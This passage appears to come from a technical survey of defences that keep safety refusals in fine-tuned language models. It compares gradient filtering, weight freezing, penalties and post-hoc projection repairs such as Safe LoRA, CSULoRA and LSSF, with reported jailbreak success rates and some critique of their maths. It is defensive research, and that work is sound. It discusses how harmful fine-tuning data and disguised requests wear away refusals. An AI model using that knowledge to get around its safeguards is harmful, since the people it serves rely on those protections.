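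In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) froze safety-critical neurons while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca. This preserved the model's refusals only when they trained on ten examples and froze more than half of the neurons they had identified. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways that bypass the frozen neurons.

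Freezing individual weights can fail to protect a model's refusals, as a layer with two inputs and one output shows. Suppose harmful prompts produce the input (1, 1), so the layer's output on them is the sum of its two weights. If the provider freezes only the first weight, training can still change the second, and an update of [0, 3] moves that output by 3. Freezing the sum instead also removes one degree of freedom, but it keeps the output on harmful prompts fixed while letting training change the output on other inputs. For example, an update of [3, −3] changes the output on harmful prompts by 3 − 3 = 0 and the output on a task input of (1, 0) by 3.

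### WSR-Tune: changing coordinates before freezing

WSR-Tune, which Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, applies this idea to whole matrices. For each weight matrix W, the provider takes these steps:

1. Run harmful prompts with safe refusals through the aligned model, collect the layer's input at every token as the columns of H, and decompose HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are input directions, ordered by how heavily these examples use them.
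2. Rewrite the matrix in those directions as W̃ = WU. The entry W̃ᵢⱼ is the strength with which output i responds to input direction uⱼ. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives W back, so the model behaves as before.
3. Score each entry by how sensitive the loss on the refusals is to it: Gᵢⱼ = Σ |∂L(x)/∂W̃ᵢⱼ|, summed over the safety examples x.
4. Freeze the highest-scoring share of entries in each layer, 10% by default, and train the rest on the customer's data.

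Freezing the entry W̃ᵢⱼ means that

eᵢᵀ ΔW uⱼ = 0,

where eᵢᵀ picks out row i of the update. Output i can no longer change its response to direction uⱼ, though other outputs may. This is an input-side constraint, like GuardSpace's, with a separate set of blocked directions for each output. It is also looser. GuardSpace tries to block every direction that the sampled prompts use, whereas WSR-Tune blocks only the combinations of output and direction with the largest gradients, so a layer's output on harmful prompts can still move.

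Kim and colleagues measured how much of the layers' input signal the frozen entries cover, using examples not used to choose those entries. With rotation, the frozen entries covered 53.0% of the signal on safety examples and 35.9% on GSM8K. Without rotation, the same procedure covered 32.1% and 28.7%. Rotation makes freezing more selective, but it still leaves almost half of the safety signal unprotected and constrains more than a third of the task signal.

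### How much of WSR-Tune's gain comes from the mask

The mask is the list of frozen entries. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K in three ways to separate the mask's effect from the rotation's. They tested each model on AdvBench requests in four forms, as written and as disguised by each of three automated methods for getting past refusals. They counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with a known refusal phrase. The table gives the average success rate over the four forms.

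| Training | Jailbreak success (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain full fine-tuning | 20.78 | 41.17 |
| Mask in the original coordinates | 9.17 | 40.41 |
| Mask after rotation (WSR-Tune) | 6.90 | 38.99 |

WSR-Tune lowers jailbreak success by 13.88 points. The mask alone accounts for 11.61 of those points, or about 84%, and lowers accuracy by 0.76 points. Rotation accounts for the other 2.27 points and lowers accuracy by 1.42. The model with ordinary fine-tuning still refused every request in its original wording, so the whole difference comes from disguised requests.

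A gain of 2.27 points is hard to tell from chance. All the runs used the same random seed, but another check gives an idea of the noise. Kim and colleagues repeated WSR-Tune after reordering each layer's outputs and flipping some of their signs. This only relabels the coefficients, so the procedure freezes the same ones and, in exact arithmetic, training takes the same steps. Jailbreak success nevertheless came out at 8.38%, only 0.79 points below the result for the mask in the original coordinates. Success was 6.82% with 1% of entries frozen, 6.90% with 10%, 8.07% with 30% and 5.06% with 50%, so the share frozen had no steady effect either. The ablation also doesn't include a randomly chosen mask, which would show whether it matters which entries are frozen.

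Rotation helped much more in another experiment, which used a Llama-2-7B that had received separate safety tuning. Fine-tuning raised the model's average jailbreak success rate to 53.84%. Freezing 10% of the weights in the original coordinates lowered the rate to 33.95%, and freezing 10% after rotation lowered it to 14.67%, so freezing and rotation each accounted for about half of the reduction. Freezing 50% without rotation lowered the rate only to 18.43%. This experiment is stronger evidence for rotation than the ablation.

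### AsFT: a penalty on leaving the alignment difference

AsFT, short for "anchoring safety in fine-tuning", is a soft constraint. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the alignment difference V, the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. They reason that V records what the developer's safety training changed, so movement along it should be safe. With the projector

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

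they split the update into CΔW, which lies along V, and (I − C)ΔW, which does not. They then train on

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

with λ = 1 by default. Movement along V costs nothing, and the model can still move in any other direction if the task gain is worth the charge.

The reasoning behind the penalty builds on work by Peng and colleagues, who changed a model's weights in random directions and found that it stayed safe up to a certain distance, then abruptly became unsafe. They called the safe region a safety basin. Yang and colleagues argue that this basin is narrow, meaning long in one direction and short in another. They measured how far the weights could move before safety failed, both along V and along a harmful direction that they obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data.

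| Model | Tolerated distance along V | Tolerated distance in the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The AsFT paper also reports that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to V, with an average cosine of 0.0006 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Since nobody knows in advance which harmful direction a customer's data will favour, AsFT penalises every direction perpendicular to V.

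The measurements don't support that last step. In a space this large, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices typically has a magnitude of about 0.0002, so a value of 0.0006 does not distinguish harmful updates from random directions. (The random directions in the paper had a cosine of 0.0085 with V, which is oddly high for random directions.) Peng and colleagues found models to be fairly robust in random directions, which are also nearly perpendicular to V. The penalised space therefore contains many harmless directions along with the harmful ones.

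The formula is also ambiguous about how much it penalises. If V is a square matrix of full rank, C is the identity and the penalty is zero for every update. If V is instead flattened into one long vector, as it is when computing a cosine, C keeps a single direction and the penalty is very close to λ‖ΔW‖², which penalises any movement away from the aligned model. In an ablation, Yang and colleagues penalised movement along V instead, and the harmful score stayed high. They take this as evidence that direction matters, but such a penalty would barely affect updates with almost no component along V. A run with a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖² would show whether V contributes anything.

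The penalty reduced harm in tests. With 1,000 AG News examples, 10% of them harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score fell from 17.6% to 4.0% while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On GSM8K, the harmful score fell from 56.0% to 14.4%. Accuracy dropped only when λ exceeded 10.

Yang and colleagues also tried a version for providers who lack the base model's weights. This version uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers training away from them. Averaged over five sizes of the AG News dataset, the harmful score was 14.8% with plain fine-tuning, 9.0% with this version and 3.2% with the standard one. Much of AsFT's protection seems to come from limiting weight changes in directions that the harmful data did not identify.

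### SafeGrad: removing conflict from each step

Freezing and penalties both refer to something fixed before training. SafeGrad, from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, decides at every step what to remove. It computes one gradient, g_user, on a batch of the customer's data and another, g_align, on a batch of safety examples. A training step moves the weights against the gradient. If the two gradients have a negative dot product, a step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss, and SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

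g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align.

If the dot product is zero or positive, g′ = g_user. The weights then move against

g_final = g′ + ρ g_align,

where ρ is 1 by default.

If g_user = (1, −5) and g_align = (1, 1), their dot product is −4 and ‖g_align‖² is 2, so g′ = (1, −5) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, −3). With a small learning rate η, the losses change approximately as follows.

| Gradient used for the step | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
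|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone, (1, −5) | −26η | +4η |
| Sum of the two gradients, (2, −4) | −22η | +2η |
| Task gradient after filtering, (3, −3) | −18η | 0 |
| SafeGrad's full step, (4, −2) | −14η | −2η |

The second row corresponds to adding a safety loss to the task loss. Safety still gets worse in this case because the task gradient is larger. Filtering the gradients prevents this but slows progress on the task.

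The rule is a hard constraint on each step but doesn't limit the total update. It removes a single direction, which changes from batch to batch, so over many steps the weights can end up anywhere. The result also holds only for small steps and plain gradient descent. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, which rescales the gradient and can undo a projection. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by the same amount, so (4, −2) acts like (1, −1) and the safety loss no longer falls.

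Yi and colleagues compute the safety gradient from the KL divergence between the aligned model's next-word probabilities and those of the model in training. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This loss compares the probabilities of all possible next words, whereas an ordinary refusal loss counts only the words of one sample refusal. Fine-tuning starts from the aligned model, so the loss and its gradient are zero at first, and the filter can act only once the model's behaviour on the safety prompts has begun to drift.

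### What SafeGrad achieved, and which part did it

In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 SST-2 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. SafeGrad used 100 safety examples. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
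|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.36 | 94.29 |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.84 | 94.22 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.02 | 93.71 |

Mixing in safety examples works as well as SafeGrad when few of the customer's examples are harmful, but it fails as the harmful share grows, while SafeGrad's score barely changes. The harmful training examples, the safety examples and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails or an extension of it, so the experiment gives little information about other kinds of harmful request.

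The KL loss accounts for part of this result. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 54.1% after plain fine-tuning, 11.7% when SafeGrad used an ordinary refusal loss and 4.4% when it used the KL loss. The difference between the two losses was larger with only ten safety examples, when the score was 31.5% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the KL loss. The ordinary version used about twice as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, and the KL version used almost four times as much because it also has to run the original model.

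None of the ablations adds the KL loss without filtering the gradient. That comparison would be useful because the filter removes very little of each step. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 on clean data and −0.16 when every customer example was harmful, and removing a component with a cosine of −0.16 still leaves 98.7% of the gradient's length. Small corrections can add up over a thousand steps, but much of the benefit may come from adding the safety gradient at every step.

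On clean data the filter has no conflict to remove on average, but individual steps can still have one. If the cosines scatter evenly around 0.02, almost half of them could be negative. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which also trains on a task loss and a safety loss together, reports conflict in a large fraction of steps. It picks one of the two gradients at random and removes the part that opposes the other, so that the task gradient is not always the one changed. This weakens the protection. If the safety gradient is the one changed in the example above, and the two are then added, the safety loss rises by about 2.6η.

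### Filtering against a subspace

A gradient from one batch is a noisy guide to what safety requires. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that gradients from safety examples lie in a few directions, while task gradients spread over many more, and that the two often conflict. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), instead uses gradients to estimate a small safety subspace, then removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with it. A single example is enough to estimate the subspace's main direction.

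With UUᵀ as the projector onto a subspace, removing everything inside it from a gradient g gives

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg).

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies this formula in reverse, to reduce the damage that safety training does to a model's general abilities. U holds directions that matter for those abilities, and the projection removes them from the safety gradient. The method recomputes U at regular intervals because the directions change as the weights do. SPF is more selective than the formula because it targets only the conflicting components, so it should not block a task step that also improves safety.

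If safety gradients occupy few directions, filtering them out should have little effect on task performance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that SPF kept task performance and restored nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the training data were adversarial. They also prove that the task training converges while the loss of safety stays within a bound, though this still allows some drift.

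### Full training and adapters

WSR-Tune's exact constraint depends on training the full matrix, where each coefficient is a separate number that the provider can freeze. In a LoRA adapter, each coefficient of the update is a sum of products of entries in B and A, so freezing an entry of A alone does not fix the coefficient. Suppose the rank is 1 and the coefficient to protect is 2, the product of an entry of 1 in B and an entry of 2 in A. If the provider freezes the entry of A and training raises the entry of B to 1.5, the coefficient becomes 3.

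Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their adapter version, WSR-LoRA. WSR-LoRA initializes the adapter from the strongest singular components of W, rotates A into the safety directions as Ã = AU, and freezes the 30% of entries in B and Ã with the largest safety gradients. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with GSM8K, this still reduced jailbreak success from 25.86% with ordinary LoRA to 7.42%, while accuracy fell from 36.16% to 33.45%.

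AsFT is easier to apply to low-rank adapters, because its penalty applies to the whole weight update, which the provider can compute as the product BA of the adapter's two matrices. Yang and colleagues used rank-8 adapters in their main experiments and report that the penalty also works when fine-tuning updates all the weights.

SafeGrad's rule applies to whichever parameters are being trained. With an adapter, both gradients are taken with respect to the entries of A and B, and a small filtered step leaves the safety loss unchanged, as it would in full training. An adapter has few trainable parameters, so the safety gradient takes up little memory. In full training of a model with 7 billion parameters, the safety gradient is another 7 billion numbers at every step.

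## The case for repairing afterwards: projecting the finished update

All the training-time constraints above require the provider to change the training run. *SLDR* (2026) lists this as a drawback, along with some methods' need for safety data, guardrail models or assumptions about customers' data. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety measures during fine-tuning make training more complex and expensive, and may limit the model's general abilities.

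Post-hoc repair leaves the training alone, including the number of passes over the data and the learning rate, which customers of commercial services can choose. *TRACE* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider prepares a safety correction offline, once, and applies it after each customer's training. It also gives a formula that covers most repairs based on projection:

W_repaired = W + P₁ΔW + P₂S.

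W is the aligned model's weight matrix, ΔW is the customer's update and S is a safety correction. The matrices P₁ and P₂ determine how much of each to use, and in which directions.

Supporters of repair also argue that it can be tailored to the changes training actually made. The provider can examine each layer of the finished update, change the ones that have drifted in a suspicious direction and leave the rest as the customer trained them. If the repaired model is still unsafe, or has lost too much of its ability to do the task, the provider can return to the saved update and try a different setting, rerunning only the repair and the tests.

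Repairing the weights after training doesn't allow for the compensation that made constrained training do better in the two-parameter example. But if the repair needs to change only a few layers, there may be little to compensate for.

### How Safe LoRA works

Safe LoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, needs the weights of the aligned model and the base model, but no safety examples and no further training. For each weight matrix that has an adapter, the provider takes these steps:

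1. Compute the alignment difference, V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Turn V into a matrix that acts on the output side of the update. The exact projector is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, as in AsFT. Safe LoRA normally uses a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the finished update by C. Because ΔW = BA, the provider only has to replace B with CB, and the result is still an adapter of the same rank.
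4. Measure how far the multiplication has turned the update, using the cosine between the two versions: cos = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖CΔW‖_F). The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
5. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, use CΔW in place of ΔW. Otherwise leave the update as it is.

A higher τ changes more layers. The provider can also fix the number of layers in advance and change those with the lowest cosines.

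With an exact projector, the cosine equals ‖ĈΔW‖_F/‖ΔW‖_F, the fraction of the update's length that lies in the subspace. Suppose an update is the column (3, 4) and the subspace is the first coordinate axis. The projected update is then (3, 0), and the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would leave this update unchanged, while 0.7 would replace it with (3, 0).

Safe LoRA rests on the same idea as AsFT, that an update makes the model less safe when it departs from V. Hsu and colleagues expect projecting the update onto V to keep the model both safe and good at the task. The projected update lies in the chosen subspace, but it may no longer solve the task. Besides safety training, V also reflects everything else the developer taught the chat model, such as following instructions and holding a conversation.

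Providers without the base model can fine-tune the aligned model on a few harmful examples and use the result in the base model's place. Hsu and colleagues compared the two options on an adapter trained only on harmful data and found almost the same harmfulness scores.

### Results on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma

The main experiments used rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers, 64 matrices in all. Hsu and colleagues call each of these matrices a layer when they count how many they changed. The table gives both of the paper's safety measures, GPT-4's average harmfulness grade and the share of answers with no refusal phrase. The task score for the dialogue summaries is word overlap. For the other datasets, it is the score on MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

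| Training data | Method | Harmfulness (1–5) | No refusal phrase (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Aligned model | 1.058 | 3.03 | 6.31 on MT-Bench, 34% on summaries |
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76 | 4.54 |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 3.03 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 2.63 | 45.45 | 50.66% |
| 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 1.297 | 8.79 | 49.79% |
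| Alpaca | LoRA | 2.25 | 86.67 | 5.06 |
| Alpaca | Safe LoRA | 1.09 | 6.67 | 5.62 |

When the fine-tuning data was purely harmful, Hsu and colleagues applied C to all 64 matrices, and the repaired model scored almost exactly the same as the aligned model on every measure. This result looks the most impressive but has the least practical value. An adapter trained only on harmful data contains nothing a legitimate customer would want, so the provider could have got the same result by deleting it.

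The dialogue summaries are a better test because the model had something useful to learn. With τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA changed only 7 of the 64 matrices. This cut harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.297 and kept about 95% of the improvement in summary quality. Larger shares of harmful data required more changes. At 30%, Hsu and colleagues changed 18 matrices and harmfulness fell from 3.460 to 1.233. At 50%, they changed 34 and harmfulness fell from 3.915 to 1.312, while the summary score was still 49.71%.

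These numbers are somewhat noisy. For what appears to be the same 10% mixture, the paper reports a harmfulness of 2.63 for the unrepaired model in one experiment and 1.533 in another. On Alpaca, Safe LoRA's MT-Bench score is 5.62 in the main comparison and 6.35 in a comparison of the matrices C and Ĉ.

Safe LoRA worked less well on other models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and contaminated dialogues, it had to change about 35% of the matrices to lower harmfulness from 1.65 to 1.268. Adding a few safety examples to the training data instead lowered harmfulness slightly further, to 1.236, with nearly the same summary quality. On clean dialogues, Safe LoRA reduced Llama-3's summary score from 49.04% to 47.64% and barely changed harmfulness, from 1.16 to 1.15. Hsu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to Llama-3's weaker original alignment, which they think makes V less informative.

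On Gemma, harmfulness fell from 3.803 to 2.209, but 32.42% of answers still had no refusal phrase, and the summary score dropped by about 3.5 points. Safe LoRA still beat the two other defences in that test, both of which added examples to the training data.

The best threshold also varies between models. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues report that the released code uses τ = 0.5. They tried 0.35 on newer models and found that it changed very few matrices and made almost no difference.

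### What the two matrices do to an update

A small example shows that Ĉ and C behave very differently. The calculations here follow from the formulas and are not results from the Safe LoRA paper. Let V = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then VᵀV = diag(9, 1), and

Ĉ = diag(3 × 1/9 × 3, 1 × 1 × 1) = diag(1, 1).

The exact projector is the identity, so it leaves every update unchanged. This is the problem already noted for AsFT, and it arises with any invertible V, because

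V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I.

The cosine is then 1 for every update, so no threshold below 1 would trigger a repair. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are 4,096 by 4,096. If the developer trained all the weights to make the chat model, V is almost certainly invertible, because it fails to be only when one column is an exact linear combination of the others. Ĉ can remove part of an update when V has a low rank, for example because the developer did the safety training with a LoRA adapter.

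For the same V, the faster formula gives

C = diag(9, 1)/√10 ≈ diag(2.85, 0.32).

C nearly triples the first coordinate and cuts the second to about a third, and applying it again repeats the distortion, so it is not a projector. C also scales with the size of V. Dividing V by 10 divides VVᵀ by 100 and ‖V‖_F by 10, so C becomes ten times smaller even though V points in the same directions.

| V | Ĉ applied to (1, 1) | C applied to (1, 1) | Cosine using C |
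|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2.85, 0.32) | 0.78 |
| diag(0.3, 0.1) | (1, 1) | (0.285, 0.032) | 0.78 |
| diag(0.003, 0.001) | (1, 1) | (0.00285, 0.00032) | 0.78 |
| diag(3, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.71 |

The cosine does not depend on the size of V, so the test picks the same layers whether C will enlarge the update or almost erase it.

Using C also means that the cosine no longer measures the fraction of the update inside a subspace. If V is diag(3, 1), an update of (0, 1) has a cosine of 1, because C shortens it without turning it. It passes the test even though it lies entirely in V's weaker direction. The lowest cosine that any single-column update can have with this V is 0.6, for the update (1, 3), so τ = 0.35 or 0.5 would never select one. Real alignment differences have thousands of directions of widely varying strength, which allows much lower cosines. A low cosine then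 means that C would keep mainly a small part of the update, in V's strong directions, and suppress the rest, which is a reasonable sign that the update departs from V.

### How much of the repair is shrinkage

If V has small entries, C shrinks nearly every update. For an n by n matrix, C multiplies the output direction uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F, where σᵢ is the matching singular value of V. The average of these factors is ‖V‖_F/n, which is the root-mean-square of V's entries. In the example with V = diag(3, 1), the factors are 2.85 and 0.32, and their average is 1.58, the same as the root-mean-square of V's entries.

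Entries in the weight matrices of large language models are typically a few hundredths or less, and the differences between a base model and its chat version are smaller still. If those differences are about 0.001, a value assumed for illustration, then in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix ‖V‖_F would be about 4.1 and the average factor 0.001. Even a direction that accounted for 5% of V's total squared size would have a factor of only about 0.2 (0.05 × 4.1). Applying C to a layer would then nearly switch off its adapter.

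The results on purely harmful data fit this account. After Hsu and colleagues applied C everywhere, the model's harmfulness, refusal rate and MT-Bench score all returned to the aligned model's values. The same happened when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Harmfulness fell from 4.71 to 1.05, and MT-Bench rose from 4.325 to 6.401. This account would also explain why a base model and a deliberately corrupted model worked equally well as the starting point for V, since either starting point could give a C that removes most of the update.

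Shrinkage can still be a useful repair. With contaminated dialogues, changing 7 matrices restored most of the safety, and leaving the other 57 unchanged preserved performance on the task. If the repair works mainly by shrinking the update, V's main contribution would be choosing the layers. Two controls could measure V's role: deleting the update in the same 7 matrices, and applying C to 7 matrices chosen at random. The paper's ablations vary the number of changed matrices but include neither control.

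The measure Hsu and colleagues use to tell harmful training from harmless training has a similar problem. They score each layer as 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖), and the overall score for Llama-2 was 0.80 after Alpaca, 0.73 after the contaminated dialogues and 0.45 after purely harmful data. They take the 0.45 as a sign that training moved in an unsafe direction, and applied C to every matrix for that reason. But doubling an update also lowers its score without changing its direction, so the score cannot distinguish an unsafe update from a large one.

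The results with the exact projector are harder to explain. If Ĉ were the identity, harmfulness after training on purely harmful data would have stayed at 4.66. Hsu and colleagues report these scores for Llama-2:

| Training data | Measure | With C | With Ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Harmfulness | 1.055 | 1.18 |
| 100 harmful examples | MT-Bench | 6.34 | 5.96 |
| Alpaca | Harmfulness | 1.05 | 1.06 |
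| Alpaca | MT-Bench | 6.35 | 6.30 |

The computed Ĉ evidently removed most of the harmful update, so it can't have been the identity. One possible reason is numerical error. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 million. Single-precision arithmetic carries only about seven digits, so the computed inverse may be badly wrong. Another possibility is that the software treated very small singular values as zero. Ĉ would then be a true projector onto V's stronger directions, which could remove much of the update. Reporting the rank of Ĉ, or how much of the update was left after multiplication, would help distinguish these explanations.

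### CSULoRA: shrinking by degrees

CSULoRA also starts from the alignment difference but avoids both problems. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues keep only V's strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of its squared size. This gives a true projector even when V is invertible, and the size of V no longer matters. They build one projector for the output side, P_L, and one for the input side, P_R, and use them to split the update into four blocks:

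- P_LΔWP_R is aligned on both sides.
- P_LΔW(I − P_R) is aligned only on the output side.
- (I − P_L)ΔWP_R is aligned only on the input side.
- (I − P_L)ΔW(I − P_R) is aligned on neither side.

Safe LoRA either leaves a layer alone or multiplies its whole update by C. CSULoRA instead looks for an update X that stays close to the original but has less in the last three blocks. It minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖_F² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖_F²,

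where the sum covers those three blocks and λ_b is the penalty on block b. The blocks are perpendicular to one another, so each has its own separate solution. Setting the derivative for one block to zero gives X_b − ΔW_b + λ_bX_b = 0, and therefore

X_b = ΔW_b/(1 + λ_b).

The block that is aligned on both sides has no penalty and stays as it was.

The penalties come from the update itself. If E_b is the squared size of block b and E_aligned that of the fully aligned block, then

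λ_b = E_b/(E_aligned + 0.05 × E_total).

The larger a block is relative to the aligned one, the more it shrinks. The 0.05 term caps the penalty λ_b at 20, even when the aligned block is almost empty, so at least 1/21 of every block remains. The table applies the formula to two invented updates, one mostly aligned with V and one mostly outside it.

| Block | Update 1: share of squared size | Update 1: multiplied by | Update 2: share of squared size | Update 2: multiplied by |
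|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned on both sides | 60% | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| Output side only | 20% | 0.76 | 15% | 0.40 |
| Input side only | 10% | 0.87 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Neither side | 10% | 0.87 | 60% | 0.14 |

The first update keeps 93% of its length and the second only 33%. CSULoRA therefore needs no threshold for choosing layers, although someone still has to choose the 95% and the 0.05.

Scaling the blocks by different amounts can double the rank of the update, so a last step replaces the update with the closest matrix of the original rank. The customer gets back an adapter of the same shape, but this replacement slightly alters the solution, including the block that the formula left untouched.

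Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested CSULoRA on adapters trained with 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. They counted an answer to an AdvBench request as a successful attack if it contained no refusal pattern. They measured utility as the average score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer, such as a word limit.

| Model | Method | Attack success (%) | Utility (%) |
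|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Aligned model | 2.69 | 73.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LoRA | 60.58 | 82.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Aligned model | 2.50 | 76.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | LoRA | 48.85 | 84.42 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | CSULoRA | 1.35 | 85.78 |

The repair restored refusals on both models. It removed 40% of the improvement in instruction-following on Llama and none on Gemma. Each model had only one training run, and a search for refusal patterns does not show whether an answer is harmful.

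Part of CSULoRA's effect may also come from shrinkage, since it shortens any update that lies mostly outside the aligned blocks. Comparing it with an adapter scaled by a single number to the same final length would show how much the four blocks add. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace is a noisy and incomplete stand-in for safety and may include directions the developer's training changed for other reasons.

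### Safe Delta: choosing which changes to keep

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA assess an update by its direction relative to V, so they may weaken an update that departs from V because it teaches the model something new and harmless. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much the update has reduced safety, then keeps the parts that preserve as much task performance as possible while limiting the total safety loss.

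This is like packing a bag with a weight limit. Suppose a finished update has four parts with these invented task gains and safety costs:

| Part | Task gain | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2 |
| b | 6 | 6 |
| c | 3 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 4 |

If the limit on the reduction in safety is 4, the best choice is to keep a and c, which gives a gain of 11 and reduces safety by 3. If the limit is 13, the whole update is within it. An update from clean data that reduces safety only a little can therefore go through unchanged, however far it points away from V.

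The parts that remain still reduce safety somewhat, so Safe Delta adds a compensation vector to offset the loss. Suppose the safety loss from two weight changes x₁ and x₂ is ½(2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²). Keeping x₁ = 1 for the task and setting x₂ to zero leaves a safety loss of 1. Setting x₂ to −1 instead halves the loss to 0.5, because the second change partly cancels the effect of the first. Safe Delta uses this kind of adjustment to recover safety, whereas constrained training can use it to improve the task. The adjustment does not affect task performance if the task does not depend on x₂, but otherwise it can undo some of what the customer's training achieved.

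An earlier method, IRR (Identify, Remove, and Recalibrate; Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), removes the parts of the update that it identifies as unsafe and then adjusts the rest. Wu and colleagues report that it improved safety after both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues designed Safe Delta for services whose customers upload very different datasets, because a setting that suits one job can leave another unsafe or damage its task performance. In tests on four datasets, with varied sizes and other settings, Safe Delta consistently preserved safety without reducing the model's gains from harmless data. Its success depends on its estimate of safety loss, which has the same role as V in Safe LoRA. If the estimate misses a kind of harm, Safe Delta can keep the changes that cause it.

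### LSSF: adding a safety component back

The repairs so far weaken or remove parts of the customer's update. LSSF leaves the update whole and adds a safety correction to it. In the formula from *TRACE*, P₁ is the identity and P₂ filters the correction. Zhou and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model for three passes on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers. Subtract the resulting unsafe weights from the aligned weights to get the safety vector, S = W_aligned − W_unsafe.
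2. Run 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the aligned model. For each weight matrix, record the layer's outputs, standardise them and find their strongest directions by singular value decomposition.
3. Choose how many directions to keep, and put them in the columns of U. The projector is P = UUᵀ.
4. Add αPS to the fine-tuned model's weights, where α sets the strength of the repair.

The projection matters because the safety vector also contains changes unrelated to safety. Training a model to answer harmful requests affects its general abilities too, and reversing that training adds those side effects to the customer's model with the opposite sign. Zhou and colleagues expect the safety part to lie in a few directions and the side effects to lie mostly in others.

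An entropy rule sets the number of directions kept for each matrix. If pᵢ is a direction's share of the total squared singular values, its contribution to the entropy is −pᵢ log pᵢ. The rule adds directions, strongest first, until their contributions pass a fraction η of the total entropy. With shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, the first two directions hold 90% of the total squared singular values but only 66% of the entropy, so a threshold of η = 0.8 would keep three. The entropy rule tends to keep more weak directions than a rule based on size because it gives them more weight.

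LSSF can also strengthen the leading directions. Zhou and colleagues multiply each column of U by a weight, then multiply the new matrix by its own transpose, which squares each weight. A weight of 2.5 on the strongest direction therefore multiplies that part of the correction by 6.25. With any weight other than 1, the matrix is no longer a projector, but the amplification is deliberate, unlike in Safe LoRA.

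In one of their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AG News with some harmful examples mixed in. The model then refused only 4% of AdvBench requests. After the repair, it refused every request in AdvBench and two other harmful sets, and its accuracy on the news task fell only from 86% to 85%. When they trained all the weights on medical questions instead, the repair raised AdvBench refusals from 11% to 99%, while word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.53 to 0.50.

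A separate experiment gives more direct evidence for the projection. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1's weights so that the model would resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers, then added only the projected part of the resulting weight change to the original model.

| Model | AdvBench refusals (%) | IFEval (%) | BBH reasoning test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87 | 81.65 | 68.29 |
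| After the extra safety training | 98 | 35.01 | 20.03 |
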